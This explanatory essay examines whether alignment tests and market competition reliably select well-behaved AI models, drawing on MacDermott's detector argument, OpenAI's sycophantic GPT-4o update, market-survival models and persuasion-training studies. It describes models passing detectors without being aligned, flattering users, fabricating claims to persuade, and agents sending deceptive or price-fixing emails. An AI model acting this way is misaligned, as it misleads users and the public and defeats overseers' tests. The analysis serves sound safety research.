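Developers can use an alignment test to choose among finished models, or they can train a model to pass it. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that these lead to very different results. Suppose a developer has a list of training methods, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. There is also a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The developer trains a model by a random method from the list, tests it, and discards it if it fails, until one passes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that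 a model which passes is aligned are

(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

so there is a 50% chance that the accepted model is aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer should expect to train five or six.

Now suppose the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective. MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass. Training will probably find that change, so the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. He compares this to offering a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate "I want a million pounds", the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster announcing the question and the prize, the first person to read it will look up the answer.

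The difference is partly in selection strength. Picking one of ten finished models makes any type of model at most ten times as common as it was in the pool, which is at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of selection. Training on 100,000 answers graded pass or fail could in principle supply up to 100,000 bits. Training can also create types of models that weren't in the original pool.

A limit of 3.3 bits does not guarantee a good choice, however. In the example of the perfect record, the best of ten models after 300 tests has a little under a 10% chance of being one that recognizes tests, because that is the chance that the ten include such a model. The winner is therefore sound about 90% of the time, no more often than a random pick. The 83% in the table requires much stronger selection, since the developer would have to test about 83 models on average to find one with a perfect record.

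MacDermott considers the objection that aligned models may be rarer, and detectors worse, than in his example. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned models to pass, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. He accepts this but notes that several independent detectors could together be as effective as one very good one. With his original numbers, a model that passed two independent tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

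A commenter on the post doubted that the training methods succeed or fail independently, since alignment may be easy and many methods work, or hard and almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. Retrying until a model passes then gives an aligned model only 10% of the time, because if no method works, the developer continues until a misaligned model passes. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who has already discarded several models should therefore trust the next pass less. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only if some methods work and others don't, but thought that some would fail even if alignment is easy.

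Another commenter denied that there is a sharp line between the two uses of a test, because ordinary training objectives already reward some behaviour that goes with alignment, and leaving out one more measure doesn't keep the model free of that influence. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a longer response, holds that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve, because what the developer leaves out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on proxies for good behaviour can help produce it, and notes that current language models already seem fairly well aligned in some important ways.

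These replies weaken the claim that training against a detector is always hopeless. The outcome depends on whether passing the test without being aligned is easier than becoming aligned, which MacDermott assumed in his example. The replies don't weaken the case for keeping a test in reserve, although such a test becomes less informative with use. MacDermott concedes that real developers don't retry at random. They study the results and choose their next attempt accordingly, and ten rounds of picking the best of ten can supply up to 33 bits of selection. One way to measure how much less informative a test has become is to train against one detector and check whether others, kept out of training, still catch the remaining misbehaviour.

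### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

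The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release evaluation that measured it. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on these impressions alone, because the signals from users were favourable. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

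The release tests missed the sycophancy because of a gap in coverage, and neither account suggests that the model recognized a test. A decision to release or not supplies at most one bit of selection, so most of the sycophancy must have come from training. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching it because they relied on users' immediate approval, which the new reward signal also measured. An answer that won a thumbs-up by flattery would tend to do well on both.

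The testers' impressions were the only evidence with a different source of error. OpenAI didn't say in its posts how often testers had felt similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge whether it should have listened to them. It later changed its rules so that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results were good, and it promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

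## Market selection over many rounds

A developer decides only once whether to release a model, but customers keep choosing afterwards. Models that lose their customers disappear and new ones take their place. Denrell and colleagues found that surviving many rounds of market selection can be almost no evidence of skill. They built the two-skill model used in the earlier hiring example to test whether long survival indicates skill.

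### Fifty firms

The simulated market has 50 firms. Each has skill 1 or skill 0 with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck. In every round, the five worst performers leave and five new firms enter, with skill drawn the same way. One version of the model fixes each firm's luck on entry, and the other redraws it every round.

In a very large market with the same rules, the share of firms that are skilled works out as follows:

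| Rounds | Normal luck, fixed | Normal luck, redrawn | Cauchy luck, fixed | Cauchy luck, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 66% | 58% | 53% |
| 15 | 72% | 80% | 65% | 56% |
| 50 | 81% | 83% | 60% | 58% |
| 100 | 84% | 83% | 56% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 83% | 51% | 58% |

Only fixed Cauchy luck produces a decline. When luck is fixed, a firm's performance never changes, so each round only raises the performance needed to survive. By the 15th round, the survivors are the best 45 of the 120 firms that have entered the market, and by the 100th they are the best 45 of 545. A hundred rounds therefore amount to a single contest for 45 places among 545 firms, and under Cauchy noise, a threshold that high selects mostly for luck. Because the threshold keeps rising, an observer who saw only performance would think the market was still improving.

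Redrawing Cauchy luck each round never causes a decline, but it doesn't produce a very good market either. Most firms in the bottom tenth are there because of terrible luck, so each round removes skilled firms almost as often as unskilled ones, and half of the newcomers are unskilled. For about the first 70 rounds, the market with fixed luck has more skilled firms.

Surviving many rounds is stronger evidence of a firm's skill when luck is redrawn each round than when it is fixed. A firm that has survived 50 rounds of redrawn Cauchy luck has about an 85% chance of being skilled, because it has passed 50 separate tests. With fixed luck the chance is 61%, because the firm has in effect passed only one test.

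### Why skilled firms begin to fail more often

The decline occurs even though skill always improves a firm's performance. It depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing just past some level, given survival up to it. An unskilled firm needs one more point of luck than a skilled one to clear any bar. The effect of raising the bar slightly depends on which group has the larger share of its surviving firms just above it.

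When luck is normally distributed, raising the bar eliminates a larger share of the unskilled firms than of the skilled ones. Raising it from 2 to 2.1 eliminates 21% of the remaining unskilled firms and 14% of the remaining skilled ones. The hazard rate of a normal distribution increases with the level, so firms that needed more luck to clear the bar are bunched more tightly above it.

The hazard rate of a Cauchy distribution eventually decreases. When the bar is at 5, raising it by 0.1 eliminates 1.9% of the remaining unskilled firms and 2.3% of the remaining skilled ones. By then, the unskilled firms with ordinary luck have already been eliminated, and most of those that remain were lucky enough to be far above the bar. Many of the skilled firms survived with less luck and are closer to the bar.

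Denrell and colleagues prove that the hazard rate of fixed luck decides what happens in general:

- If it always rises, the skilled share keeps rising.
- If it is eventually constant, the skilled share eventually stops changing. With exponential luck of mean 1, it levels off at 73% of the survivors.
- If it eventually falls, so does the skilled share.

They also show that long survival becomes uninformative, with the skilled share among survivors returning to one half, if and only if luck is long-tailed. Luck is long-tailed when a firm whose luck exceeds some very high level almost certainly exceeds that level plus one as well, so the extra point from skill makes no difference. Most familiar heavy-tailed distributions are long-tailed, including the Cauchy, Pareto and log-normal. If firms redraw their luck every round and no newcomers enter, the skilled share rises whatever the distribution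 of luck.

The decline still occurs under many changes to the rules, such as when newcomers copy the skill of a surviving firm nine times out of ten, or when no firm ever leaves and good performers gain market share instead. It can also occur when luck is not perfectly permanent. In simulations that removed the worst 35% of firms each round, the skilled share eventually fell when 90% of a firm's performance carried over to the next round, but levelled off when 80% did.

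Other changes to the model prevent the decline in skill. If firms only have to clear a fixed bar, instead of outperforming each other, the skilled share never falls. Average skill also did not fall in simulations where skill had as long a tail as luck. The model leaves out learning, and Denrell and colleagues concede that their result may not hold if successful firms invest their profits in becoming more skilled.

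### Which errors persist in an AI model

Applying this to AI models is an inference, since the firms in the simulation have fixed traits and never learn, whereas AI developers do. A new model usually builds on the one it replaces, and income from a successful model helps pay for the next. Denrell and colleagues expect their result to fail under these conditions, so it gives no reason to predict that AI models will get worse. It is still true for AI models that a long run of commercial success is good evidence of quality only if new errors keep replacing old ones.

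Some errors in judging a model last as long as it is on sale. A flaw that no buyer can see affects every purchase in the same way. Buyers who consult the same benchmark share its sampling error and faulty tasks, so a hundred companies that choose from one leaderboard are relying on a single test. A good reputation can also outlast the reasons for it, especially if buyers treat popularity as a sign of quality.

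New tasks, new users and public incidents come closer to fresh draws. A law firm and a game studio will expose different weaknesses in the same model. But their tests are rarely independent, and even moderate dependence sharply limits how much additional tests improve accuracy. If the errors of any two tests correlate at 0.5, the average of a hundred tests is about as accurate as the average of two independent tests.

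The Cauchy decline is probably the smaller worry for benchmarks, because a percentage score can't have a long tail. It is more plausible for popularity. Denrell and colleagues give the example of products that become more useful as more people use them, where early luck can grow into a very large lead. Both cases assume that luck is independent of quality. That assumption fails if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and selection can then do worse than chance.

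### How companies choose models

The best evidence on buyers comes from usage records. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses used language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Between January and December 2025, the number of available models rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies and groups creating them rose from 43 to 85.

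Leading models usually held the top position for only a few months. The ten most used models at the end of the study had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. This turnover prevents obvious stagnation, but it also means that few models last long enough to build an informative record. Suppose half of all models have a flaw that causes a public failure in 10% of months, the other half never fail, and buyers drop any model that fails. After four months, only 60% of the surviving models would lack the flaw. After two years, 93% would, but by then most buyers would have moved on to newer models.

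A developer's track record lasts longer than any one model's, and buyers seem to rely on it. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet line, most of the demand came from earlier Sonnet models and little from competitors. This could reflect well-founded trust, the difficulty of switching, or an outdated reputation, and usage data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The records show that buyers don't simply choose the model with the highest benchmark score. No single model led in every kind of use. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. Models with openly available weights cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet they stayed below 30% of usage, so buyers must care about something those benchmarks miss. They may be relying on tests on their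 own work, but brand and convenience would also fit the figures.

Direct comparison between models seems limited. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, which is consistent with buyers trying a few models and then settling on one. OpenRouter also publishes an influential ranking of models by usage, so some buyers may be following other buyers instead of testing models themselves.

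### When AI models compete for approval

If customers reward persuasion, a market might select for dishonesty. In the best-known experiment on this, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who each said what they thought of the two versions and picked one.

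El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they compared the trained models with the originals on new items, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the main results for text feedback, where the gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, in percentage points above 50%:

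| Harm measured | Model | Gain | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

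Harmful content became more common in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning hardly any more customers, so success with the audience can't fully explain the increase in harmful content.

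The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen, which was trained with a different method. The percentages are also relative changes in small numbers. For example, the 39.6% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches was an increase from about 9 to 13 pitches in 1,024.

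The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 19%, and sales misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing but doesn't show that people preferred the false ones. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications.

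*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence for each case and a larger AI model as the juror. The only substantial reward was the change in the juror's belief. With a sceptical juror that started at a 10% chance of conviction, Qwen3-4B's arguments raised this to 59% on average before training and 96% after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

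Penalising dishonest and coercive tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models then gained much less in persuasiveness. The trained models had also become worse at recognising when they had made something up, so not all of the fabrication was deliberate.

In both experiments, the researchers trained the models to succeed, which goes much further than choosing among finished models, as a market does. Wei and colleagues' analysis of 8,800 arguments is more directly relevant to selection. They compared the tactics used in each argument with the juror's final belief, adjusting for differences between cases and prompts. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. A buyer who kept only the most persuasive arguments would probably get more of both kinds of tactic.

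The link between winning and dishonesty looks weaker when models are not trained to succeed. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed simulations in which leading AI models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, although nobody had instructed or trained the models to deceive.

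A model's dishonesty was almost unrelated to how much profit it made when running a business alone, with a rank correlation of −0.07. If that holds in general, buyers who choose the most profitable model would neither favour dishonest models nor screen them out. But the comparison covers only 12 models, too few to exclude a moderate correlation in either direction. Dishonest emails became rarer over the year, even within individual businesses, so the bankruptcy of dishonest businesses can't fully explain the decline. A model was also more likely to send a dishonest email after receiving one, so honesty in this market was not fixed, unlike firms' skill in Denrell's model.

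*Evolving Deception* (2026) concludes that deception wins when agents evolve, but its baseline tests are less clear-cut. In contests between bidding agents, GPT-5's bids became more deceptive when it was explicitly permitted to deceive, but its success rate did not rise, so some deception may help an agent win even if more deception doesn't help further.

### What competition can correct

There is a good case that markets select AI models reasonably well. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a buyer usually chooses from a handful of candidates, which keeps selection weak. Buyers can also try those candidates on their own work, which gives them evidence that leaderboards lack. And customers can leave when a failure becomes public, so developers have a reason to respond quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its overly flattering GPT-4o update within three days of release.

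Competition may help even when no developer shares the buyer's aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user who consults several differently misaligned models can do as well as a user with one perfectly aligned model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users. It also states that, for a single user, the argument requires the user's goals to be a weighted combination of the providers' goals, with no negative weights.

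Suppose one provider wants the user's benefit V plus some bias B, and another wants V minus B. Averaging the two gives V, so the condition holds. But suppose both providers profit when people spend more time with their models, so that one wants V + E and the other V + 2E, where E is time spent. Removing E would then require a negative weight. Competition can therefore correct biases that point in different directions, but not one that every provider shares. The buyer must also be willing to divide work among several models, which few firms in the usage data did.

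Market selection is also limited when no buyer notices a flaw. If flawed and sound models are equally likely to keep their customers, their proportions stay the same no matter how many rounds pass. The market doesn't cause the harm in this case, but it provides no protection against it.

Markets can do worse when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from misleading advertisements and disinformation. If false claims raise sales, a company that carefully tests models before buying one to write its advertisements will favour the model that makes them. More independent tests don't help, because they only identify more accurately which model is best for the buyer, and that model is best partly because it makes the false claims that harm the public.

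Even a slight advantage adds up over many rounds. Suppose 10% of models mislead the public, and this raises their chance of surviving each round from 90% to 92%. If no new models enter, the misleading models make up 25% of the survivors after 50 rounds and half after 100. The advantage would disappear if misleading the public cost the buyer or developer as much as it earned them, for example through legal liability.

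Developers can also refuse some training jobs. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on their election task, the company's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election-related content. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.
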